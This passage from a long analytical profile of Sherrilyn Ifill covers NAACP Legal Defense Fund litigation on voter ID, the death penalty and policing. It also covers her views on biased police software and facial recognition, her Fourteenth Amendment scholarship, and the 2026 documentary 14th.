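After a trial in 2014, Judge Nelva Gonzales Ramos found that about 608,000 registered voters, 4.5 per cent of the total, lacked an accepted ID. A survey by the plaintiffs' experts found that eligible Black voters were 1.78 times as likely as white voters to lack one, and Latino voters 2.42 times as likely. The gap by income was even wider, with 21 per cent of people earning under $20,000 a year lacking an accepted ID, compared with less than 3 per cent of those earning $100,000 to $150,000.

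Texas offered a free voter ID card, but applicants generally needed a birth certificate to get one. Sammie Bates, who was born in Mississippi, testified that she had put off paying $42 for her birth certificate because her family needed the money for food.

Ramos held that SB 14 violated Section 2 through its discriminatory effect, and that legislators had also intended to discriminate. She inferred intent partly from their unusual haste and their rejection of amendments that would have softened the law. Texas said it wanted to prevent fraud and protect public confidence, aims the Supreme Court had accepted when it upheld Indiana's photo ID law in 2008. But a photo check at the polls can stop only one kind of fraud, impersonation, and Texas had obtained two convictions for it in a decade when its voters cast 20 million ballots.

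Higher courts let Texas use SB 14 in the November 2014 election anyway, because voting was about to begin. LDF had pointed out in *Shelby County* that Section 2 has this weakness, since a state can hold elections under a rule while the lawsuit over it continues.

In July 2016, the full Fifth Circuit voted nine to six to uphold the finding that the law had a discriminatory effect. It sent the question of intent back to Ramos because she had given weight to unsound evidence, including Texas's distant history of discrimination and opponents' speculation about their colleagues' motives. It also rejected her conclusion that the law amounted to a poll tax, and set aside a separate constitutional ruling because it no longer needed to decide that issue.

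For the 2016 election, the parties agreed on a temporary fix. A voter without an accepted ID could sign a declaration explaining why, show another document such as a utility bill, and cast a regular ballot. In 2017 the legislature wrote a similar procedure into law as SB 5. Ramos found discriminatory intent a second time and blocked both laws, but a Fifth Circuit panel reversed her in April 2018. It held that SB 5 cured the problem, without deciding whether she had been right about intent. Patrick Higginbotham, who had written the 1993 opinion against LDF's clients in Houston, was in the majority.

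The challenge to Texas's photo ID law, which LDF calls successful, succeeded only in part. Texas kept the requirement, but voters without an accepted ID gained a way to vote without one. The plaintiffs also recovered about $6.8 million in legal fees. In her 2018 interview with CAFE, Ifill cited the finding that Texas had intended to discriminate. The trial judge made that finding twice, but no appeals court ever upheld it. This mattered because a finding of intent could have let a court put Texas back under preclearance.

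The number of people without ID also overstates how many the law kept from voting, because some would not have voted and others could get an ID. Cantoni and Pons (2021), in *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters*, compared states from 2008 to 2018 and found no significant fall in turnout, overall or for any racial group. An average across states can hide the effect on people like Bates, and the Fifth Circuit held that plaintiffs did not have to prove lower turnout. Still, the study weakens the broader claim that such laws decide elections by reducing Black turnout.

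### Capital punishment and policing

LDF won its most complete victory of these years in *Buck v. Davis*, a death penalty case. A Harris County jury had convicted Duane Buck of murdering two people in 1995. Under Texas law, the jurors could sentence him to death only if they agreed that he was likely to be violent in the future. His own lawyer called a psychologist, Walter Quijano, who had written in his report that Buck was more likely to be violent because he was Black. Quijano repeated the claim when the prosecutor questioned him.

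Texas had conceded in 2000 that similar testimony from Quijano had tainted other death sentences, but it defended Buck's, arguing that his own lawyers had introduced the evidence. Christina Swarns, LDF's litigation director, argued the appeal. In February 2017 the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 for Buck. Roberts, who had also written *Shelby County*, wrote that the law punishes people "for what they do, not who they are". He rejected the argument that the jury had heard only a little about race, writing that "some toxins can be deadly in small doses".

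The ruling let Buck reopen his case, and he later accepted a life sentence. It also corrected the Fifth Circuit's handling of prisoners' requests for permission to appeal. That court had been deciding whether a prisoner would win, when it should have asked only whether the claim was open to reasonable debate. The decision did not limit the death penalty more generally or bar predictions of dangerousness that leave out race.

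Policing became a larger part of LDF's work after officers killed Eric Garner in New York and Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. Ifill told TIME that LDF launched a reform campaign in early 2015 because the moment required "significant resources". The campaign mainly demanded accountability, since she blamed the legal system for what she called a "regime of impunity". That year, LDF and its partners settled a suit over police stops and trespass arrests in New York public housing. The settlement placed the reforms under a court-appointed monitor.

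The campaign also relied on the federal government. Since 1994 the Justice Department has been able to investigate police departments for a pattern of unconstitutional conduct and seek court-enforced reforms. Ifill said that the department under Barack Obama had been committed to this work and that William Barr, Donald Trump's attorney general from 2019, had abandoned it.

In 2020 LDF sued Attorney General William Barr over a presidential commission on law enforcement whose members all came from law enforcement. Federal law requires advisory committees to have balanced membership and meet in public. That October, Judge John Bates ruled in *LDF v. Barr* that the commission had broken this law, and he halted its work until it complied. He later allowed its report to be published with a disclaimer about the violation. The suit discredited the commission's process but did not change any police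 department's rules.

### The election commission and the charge of partisanship

LDF had used a similar approach against Trump's commission on "election integrity", created in May 2017 after he claimed that millions of people had voted illegally. LDF and an Alabama group sued that July, alleging that the commission's purpose was to discriminate against Black and Latino voters. Several other groups also sued. Trump dissolved the commission in January 2018, before any court had ruled on the discrimination claim, so LDF's suit set no legal precedent. The White House blamed the cost of litigation and states' refusal to hand over voter data.

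Before the 2020 election, LDF and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued the Postal Service on behalf of the NAACP over delays that threatened postal ballots. The service later agreed to prioritize election mail. After the vote, LDF sued Trump under the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871, accusing him of conspiring to discard Black voters' ballots in Detroit and elsewhere. That case was still undecided when Ifill left. LDF also worked with the basketball player LeBron James's voting group to recruit more than 40,000 poll worker applicants. In *A leadership change is coming to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund* (Johnson, 2021), Ifill said she was proudest of the 2020 election work.

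InfluenceWatch's *NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF)*, from a conservative research group, describes LDF as pursuing a "left-of-center agenda". Ifill had answered this kind of charge of partisanship in the CAFE interview. She said that LDF fought for Black voters whatever party they chose, and that when she worked there as a young lawyer it was "still suing Democratic governors" in the South. She added that it would be ridiculous to pretend that one party had not aligned itself with voter suppression.

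Her account of the history is accurate, and LDF's tax status bars it from endorsing candidates, but her reply does not cover everything LDF did. In September 2020 Ifill told TIME that LDF opposed any vote on Ginsburg's successor until after the next inauguration. Her reason, that people were already voting, did not depend on party, but the two parties had split on the question. The voting cases are harder to classify because most Black voters support Democrats. A rule that burdens Black voters therefore also helps Republicans, and a suit against it helps Democrats whatever the lawyers intend. Higginbotham had faced the same overlap in Houston when he tried to separate racial voting from party voting.

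### Starbucks and the argument about discretion

In April 2018 a Starbucks supervisor in Philadelphia called the police on two Black men who were waiting for a colleague and had not ordered. The men said they had been there for about two minutes. Officers arrested them, and they spent nine hours in custody. Starbucks asked Ifill and other civil rights leaders for advice, and planned to close its 8,000 American stores on 29 May for training.

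Ifill thought a single day of training could only be a start. She wanted executives trained before the staff, lessons for every new employee because turnover was high, and monitoring to find out whether the training worked.

"Discretion is the fertile soil of bias," Ifill told CAFE. The supervisor could choose whether to call the police, and the officers could choose to talk, issue a summons or make an arrest. Unnoticed prejudice could affect each choice. When the interviewer suggested that employees ask themselves whether they would have called the police on white customers, she doubted that many would answer honestly. A written policy on when to call does not depend on their honesty. She accepted that every job needs some discretion but wanted to reduce it where the consequences were serious.

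Research supports her scepticism about brief training. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies and found that the procedures could slightly shift scores on tests of unconscious bias, but found no evidence that these shifts changed behaviour. *The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD* (Worden and colleagues, 2020) randomised the order in which New York police officers took a one-day course and detected no effect on racial disparities in enforcement.

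Some evidence also supports monitoring. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. They found that diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, while making specific people responsible for progress did more. However, the study measured who became a manager and did not directly measure how staff treat customers.

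LDF's own work shows the limits of relying on rules to prevent discrimination. SB 14 left poll workers almost no discretion, yet it still burdened Black and Latino voters more. The Philadelphia store also had a rule that staff should ask people who had not bought anything to leave and call the police if they refused. Such a rule is easy to enforce selectively, and enforcing it on everyone would have meant more arrests. In May 2018, Starbucks responded by letting anyone sit in its stores without buying anything, which removed the supervisor's reason to call the police. It reversed that policy in January 2025.

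### The Supreme Court commission and the handover

President Joe Biden appointed Ifill to his commission on the Supreme Court in 2021, according to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Sherrilyn Ifill*. He asked its members, mostly law professors, to analyse proposals such as adding justices or limiting their terms, but did not require recommendations. That December, the 34 remaining members voted unanimously to send him their report. It set out the arguments and took no position on enlarging the Court, so Ifill's vote to send it does not show which reforms she favoured.

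Ifill had announced the month before that she would leave LDF in the spring. She told Black Enterprise (*NAACP LDF President Sherrilyn Ifill Steps Down After Nearly 10 Years*) that she wanted to go while the organisation was strong and her successor would have time to settle in. The board unanimously chose Nelson, who had first come to LDF as a student in 1995 and had returned at Ifill's invitation in 2014. Nelson took office on 15 March 2022, according to NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Janai S. Nelson Begins Tenure as LDF’s 8th President and Director-Counsel* (2022), in LDF's first handover from one woman to another. The cases she inherited included a challenge to another Texas voting law, SB 1, which NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *LDF Year in Review 2021* dates to the previous September.

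## Views on technology and the Fourteenth Amendment, and later posts

While she ran LDF, Ifill also made arguments about police software and social media. When she discussed her advice to Starbucks in 2018, she favoured rules that leave less room for individual discretion, and so for bias. She thought the danger of software was that it might look like the perfect version of such a rule, since a program applies the same procedure to everybody.

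### Bias in police software

She explained her reasoning in the same CAFE interview, with the former federal prosecutor Preet Bharara. The people who design and code artificial intelligence have prejudices like everyone else, and some of these end up in the product. Buyers then treat the product as scientific and impartial, so they have less reason to check it. A police department may therefore trust a biased program even if it would investigate an officer for bias.

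Finally, Ifill said that courts had no settled standards even for handling unconscious bias in people, and that it would be harder still to "unpack the bias that lives within a program". The manufacturer can say the police made the arrest, while the police can say they relied on the software. She called this "a framework for bias in which no one is responsible".

Ifill proposed three remedies. Government should regulate the technology. Companies that receive federal benefits should have to comply with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars racial discrimination in programmes receiving federal money. And people who make AI should be bound by a professional code of ethics, as lawyers and judges are.

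Title VI is a weaker tool than she made it sound. It generally covers recipients of grants and similar assistance, so it doesn't apply to a company that only sells the government a product at the market price. It does cover police departments that take federal grants, but the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs must prove intentional discrimination, and the bias Ifill described is mostly unintended. Federal agencies could still act against discriminatory effects under their own regulations, but the Justice Department removed that rule from its Title VI regulations in December 2025.

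### The letter to Axon's ethics board

As an example of ethical pressure, Ifill cited a letter to Axon, the company that makes Tasers and police body cameras. On the day Axon launched its AI ethics board, 42 organisations, including LDF, sent the board their demands, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Groups Urge Strong Ethical Review of Axon's Police Technology* (2018). Ifill put the number of organisations at 40.

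The coalition's main demand was that Axon never offer real-time facial recognition on body cameras. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Axon AI Ethics Board regarding Ethical Product Development* warned that the software would misidentify some innocent people as suspects, and that an officer who had just received a false alert might use more force than the situation required. It also warned that people would be afraid to attend protests. The groups wrote that no safeguard could reduce these risks enough. They asked Axon to write contracts that would let it withdraw products from departments that misused them, and asked the board to consult people who live in heavily policed neighbourhoods.

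In 2019 the board recommended against the feature and Axon agreed, but its chief executive, Rick Smith, promised only that the company would not sell face matching on its cameras "at this time", Complex magazine reported. Nine members of the board resigned in 2022 after Axon announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. The board had delayed the product for some years, but a company can overrule its own advisers. Software firms face no penalty comparable to the loss of licence that lawyers risk for breaking their profession's code.

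### Facial recognition and the question of accuracy

In a letter to a House subcommittee on 20 July 2021, LDF went further than anything Ifill told Bharara, saying that police should not be allowed to use facial recognition at all (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2021). Ifill was still president, but she did not sign the letter. Lisa Cylar Barrett, LDF's director of policy, signed it with her colleagues Puneet Cheema and Katurah Topps. The letter is therefore evidence of LDF's position under Ifill.

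The letter's best-known figure comes from a December 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests such software. Patrick Grother and his colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs, measuring how often each algorithm wrongly matched photographs of two different people. With many algorithms, these false matches were 10 to 100 times as frequent for Black and Asian faces as for white ones.

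That range comes from one-to-one matching, in which software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. Police usually run one-to-many searches, which compare a suspect's picture with a whole database. Results varied more in these searches. Some algorithms produced more false matches for Black women in particular, while a few of the most accurate showed no measurable gap.

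Even a small error rate can produce false matches in a large search. If a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons, a search through photographs of a million strangers would produce one false match on average. If the rate for some group is ten times higher, a search through a million members of that group would produce ten. Police can require a closer resemblance before they accept a match, but then they will miss more of the people they are looking for.

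Bharara asked Ifill whether software confused Black and Asian faces because its designers lacked diversity, and she agreed. In the NIST study, some algorithms developed in Asia had no large gap between Asian and white faces, which supports her view that it matters who builds the system. But the more likely cause is the photographs the developers used to train the software. A diverse team could produce the same errors with the same photographs, and any team could reduce them by collecting better ones.

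The leading facial recognition algorithms make far fewer errors in NIST's later tests than they did in 2019, although false-match rates still differ between groups. Wrongful arrests have continued. By January 2025, The Washington Post had identified eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a match, and found that officers had skipped basic steps such as checking alibis.

Part of the problem is the pictures police submit. LDF described officers searching with blurry security footage, artists' sketches and photographs in which they had replaced missing features with someone else's. If only 60 per cent of the face belongs to the suspect, the software can still report a 95 per cent match, because it cannot distinguish the suspect's features from those an officer added. Laboratory tests on clear photographs do not measure this kind of error.

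Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, told the subcommittee that police had arrested him at home and held him for more than 30 hours because of a false facial recognition match. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition result. The city's payment partly contradicts Ifill's fear that nobody would be responsible, although the software's maker did not pay. Williams could sue only because he had learned that police used the technology, and LDF complained that most suspects never find out.

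LDF also argued that police use of facial recognition would be too dangerous even if the software identified everyone correctly. Accurate software connected to thousands of street cameras would let police record where people go, whom they meet and which protests they attend, without suspecting them of anything. Greater accuracy strengthens this objection because it makes the tracking more reliable. LDF gave the example of Derrick Ingram, who had led a protest in New York in 2020. Police identified him with the help of facial recognition, and more than 50 officers surrounded his apartment.

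Better accuracy addresses much of Ifill's 2018 criticism of biased programs, but very little of LDF's case against surveillance. Supporters of police use can fairly reply that eyewitnesses also misidentify people, and that a ban would lose leads in serious crimes. Requiring independent evidence before an arrest, and a warrant before officers track someone, would preserve many of those leads. LDF did not think such rules were enough while police still discriminated, and asked Congress to deal with police abuses before authorising the technology. By the end of 2025, Congress had passed no general law on police use, and about fifteen states had set limits.

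### The dispute with Mark Zuckerberg

Ifill's quarrel with Facebook concerned the company's control over what voters see. Facebook had exempted politicians' statements from its fact-checking programme. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended this policy in a speech at Georgetown University on 17 October 2019, arguing that free expression had made social movements possible and citing Frederick Douglass and Martin Luther King Jr.

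Ifill answered in The Washington Post that Zuckerberg had misread the history of the civil rights movement, which "was not fought to vindicate free speech rights under the First Amendment" but for the citizenship and dignity that the Fourteenth Amendment promised Black people. She also accused him of evading responsibility for the damage done in the 2016 election, Ross reported for NBC News in *Civil rights leaders rebuke Zuckerberg's free speech address*. Russian operatives had used Facebook then to impersonate Black activists. King's daughter Bernice added that politicians' disinformation had helped create the atmosphere in which her father was assassinated.

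Four days after the speech, LDF joined 45 other organisations in a letter to Zuckerberg. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter Urging Facebook to Protect Civil Rights* (2019) accused the company of "reckless disregard for civil rights" despite years of talks with it.

Randolph May, head of the Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, replied to Ifill in *Free speech and civil rights are inextricably intertwined* (Washington Examiner, 2019). He cited two Supreme Court decisions that had protected the NAACP from hostile Southern states. In 1958 the Court stopped Alabama from forcing the organisation to hand over its membership lists, and in 1963 it stopped Virginia from restricting the organisation's litigation. May argued that without such rulings the civil rights movement might have lost decades.

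Quillette's *Mark Zuckerberg and the Changing Civil Rights Movement* conceded that Ifill's statement was "not wrong" about the movement's explicit aims. But it argued that King and his followers had relied on free speech as an ideal as well as a legal protection, knowing their enemies would use it to spread lies but believing truth would win a fair contest. The article wrongly calls Ifill president of the NAACP.

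Ifill and May were mostly answering different questions. She described the movement's goals, and he described what protected it while it pursued them. The 1958 case supports both of them. The text of the First Amendment restrains only Congress, so the Court applied freedom of association to Alabama through the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

Neither amendment settles what Facebook should do, because both restrain governments and Facebook is a private company. The practical argument was about elections. Debate can correct a bad opinion over months, but a false notice about polling dates can keep someone from voting before anybody corrects it. Zuckerberg already accepted this, and said Facebook banned voter suppression even by politicians. He and Ifill disagreed about how much counts as suppression and whether a company should decide. Facebook's parent, Meta, has since moved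 further from Ifill's position by ending its American fact-checking programme in 2025.

### Howard and the idea of refounding

After leaving LDF, Ifill focused on the Fourteenth Amendment. She held fellowships at the Ford Foundation, from 2022, and the Museum of Modern Art, and was a visiting professor at Harvard Law School in 2023–24. Howard University, where Thurgood Marshall had studied law, then gave her a chair in civil rights named after Vernon Jordan. She founded the 14th Amendment Center there, which publishes essays and historical documents and holds public events.

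Ifill's central idea is that the United States was founded a second time after the Civil War. The Thirteenth, Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments abolished slavery, established birthright citizenship and equal protection, and barred racial discrimination in voting. The historian Eric Foner called this the "second founding" in a 2019 book of that name. Ifill emphasizes who the founders were. In *We Are the Founders of the Next Iteration of Our Democracy* (2026), she includes enslaved people, abolitionists, suffragists and newspapers along with the congressmen who drafted the text. She also counts people who later gave it force, such as Wong Kim Ark, whose 1898 case confirmed that a child born in San Francisco to Chinese parents was a citizen.

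Ifill uses this history to answer activists who believe their marches and lawsuits achieved nothing. Ideas that entered the Constitution in the 1860s had taken decades to develop, and equal protection did little for Black Americans until Marshall and his colleagues defeated legal segregation almost a century later. She concludes that present efforts are preparing another refounding. The history shows that movements can succeed long after they seem to have failed, but it does not show that any particular one will, because movements that failed are less likely to be remembered.

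Her essays describe the preparation in more detail than the result. *The Making of a Third Founding* (R3 Project, 2026) lists some possibilities from a panel on which she spoke: reparations, changes to criminal law, stronger voting rights and a different Supreme Court. Ifill herself said that the number nine is "not talismanic", which suggests that she is open to changing the number of justices. Her vote on Biden's commission had left this unclear. Congress could change the number with an ordinary law, but an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. In the 1860s, Congress obtained enough ratifications partly by making them a condition for Southern states to regain their seats.

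### *Louisiana v. Callais* and the colour-blind reading

The Supreme Court made Ifill's argument more urgent on 29 April 2026, when it decided *Louisiana v. Callais*. About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, but its 2022 map gave them a majority in only one of six congressional districts. After federal courts found that this probably violated Section 2, the provision Ifill had used in Houston, the legislature drew a second majority-Black district. Other voters sued, arguing that the state had sorted people by race. Nelson, Ifill's successor at LDF, argued for the Black voters who defended the new map.

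The Court struck down the new district. The Washington Spectator's *Why Authoritarians and Their Allies Scheme So Relentlessly to Undermine Multi-Racial Democracy* (2026) described the ruling as a stake through the heart of Section 2, and Ifill called it "a crippling blow" to Black representation in the South. *Shelby County* had already ended preclearance in practice, which left Section 2 as the main federal protection against vote dilution.

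Critics of her reading of the Fourteenth Amendment start with the text, which guarantees equal protection to "any person" and never mentions race. They argue that the amendment protects individuals, so a state may not assign voters to districts by race even to help a minority. They draw on Justice John Marshall Harlan, who wrote "Our Constitution is color-blind" in his dissent from *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision upholding segregation that Thurgood Marshall's generation fought to overturn. They also argue that officials who may classify people by race for good purposes will sometimes do so for bad ones.

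Ifill's side can reply that the Congress that wrote the amendment also passed laws to help freed slaves, so it cannot have thought the amendment forbade all such help. Justice Clarence Thomas has answered that those laws classified people by former enslavement, not race. That is true of some of the laws, but the two categories overlapped so heavily in the 1860s that the distinction is weak evidence that Congress wanted government to ignore race. The history favours Ifill on whether race-conscious remedies are ever allowed, but it is much less useful for deciding when a legislature may draw a district for that purpose.

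In *The Next Refounding Will Be Anchored in the South* (2026), Ifill treated that November's elections as the voters' answer to *Callais*. Shomari Figures, the only Black congressman in Alabama whose district had been redrawn, won anyway with support from Black and white voters. Mississippi elected Scott Colom, its first Black senator since Reconstruction. Figures's victory is evidence that redrawing a district does not always silence Black voters. Colom's is less relevant to *Callais* because Senate races are statewide and not subject to redistricting. Ifill warned that such gains are fragile, noting that Blanche Bruce, elected senator from Mississippi in 1874, served one term before a former Confederate soldier took his seat.

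In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's January 2025 order on birthright citizenship, which would have denied citizenship to children born in the United States if their mother was there illegally or temporarily and their father was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. The Fourteenth Amendment grants citizenship to people born in the country and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". Trump's lawyers argued that those words require a lasting allegiance, and stressed that Wong Kim Ark's parents had lived in the country permanently and lawfully. Their opponents answered that anyone who must obey American law is subject to its jurisdiction, apart from a few old exceptions such as diplomats' children. The amendment's opponents have since turned to changing its text. The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay's follow-up constitutional documentary 14th is a slop-ridden mess* (2026) names the Florida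 congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna as a champion of repealing birthright citizenship.

### *Is This America?* and *14th*

Ifill is completing a second book, *Is This America?*, about race and the crisis in American democracy, for Penguin Press. Its title repeats a question that Fannie Lou Hamer, the Mississippi voting-rights activist, asked at the 1964 Democratic convention after describing how police had beaten her.

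Ifill makes her case to a much larger audience in *14th*, Ava DuVernay's documentary about the Fourteenth Amendment, which Netflix released on 4 December 2026. DuVernay's *13th* (2016) connected slavery to mass imprisonment. In the new film, Ifill is the main guide to the amendment's history, among a large cast of politicians, scholars and online commentators.

Critics disagreed about the film more than they did about Ifill. Weitzman (2026), in *14th review*, gave it five stars in Time Out. The A.V. Club gave it a C-minus and found it badly organised, but called Ifill its unofficial star. Sight and Sound's *14th review* (2026) praised its clear account of Reconstruction but complained that it makes viewers responsible for saving the amendment without explaining what they should do. Searles (2026), in *14th review*, made the same complaint more forcefully. The film shows immigration agents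 seizing people who say they are citizens and have papers to prove it, and Searles asked how studying the Constitution would have helped them. Knowing a right is little use to someone in custody unless a lawyer and a court can enforce it, and enforcing rights in court was the work Ifill had done at LDF.

Several reviewers also disliked DuVernay's use of AI to animate photographs of Black Americans from Reconstruction. Searles thought it disrespectful to the people in them. In The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI* (2026), DuVernay replied that she had not fabricated anyone or put words in anyone's mouth, and that audiences said the moving pictures brought them closer to the period. Her defence covers invented people and speech, but the software still had to generate the movements, and a viewer cannot tell what it added to the historical photograph.
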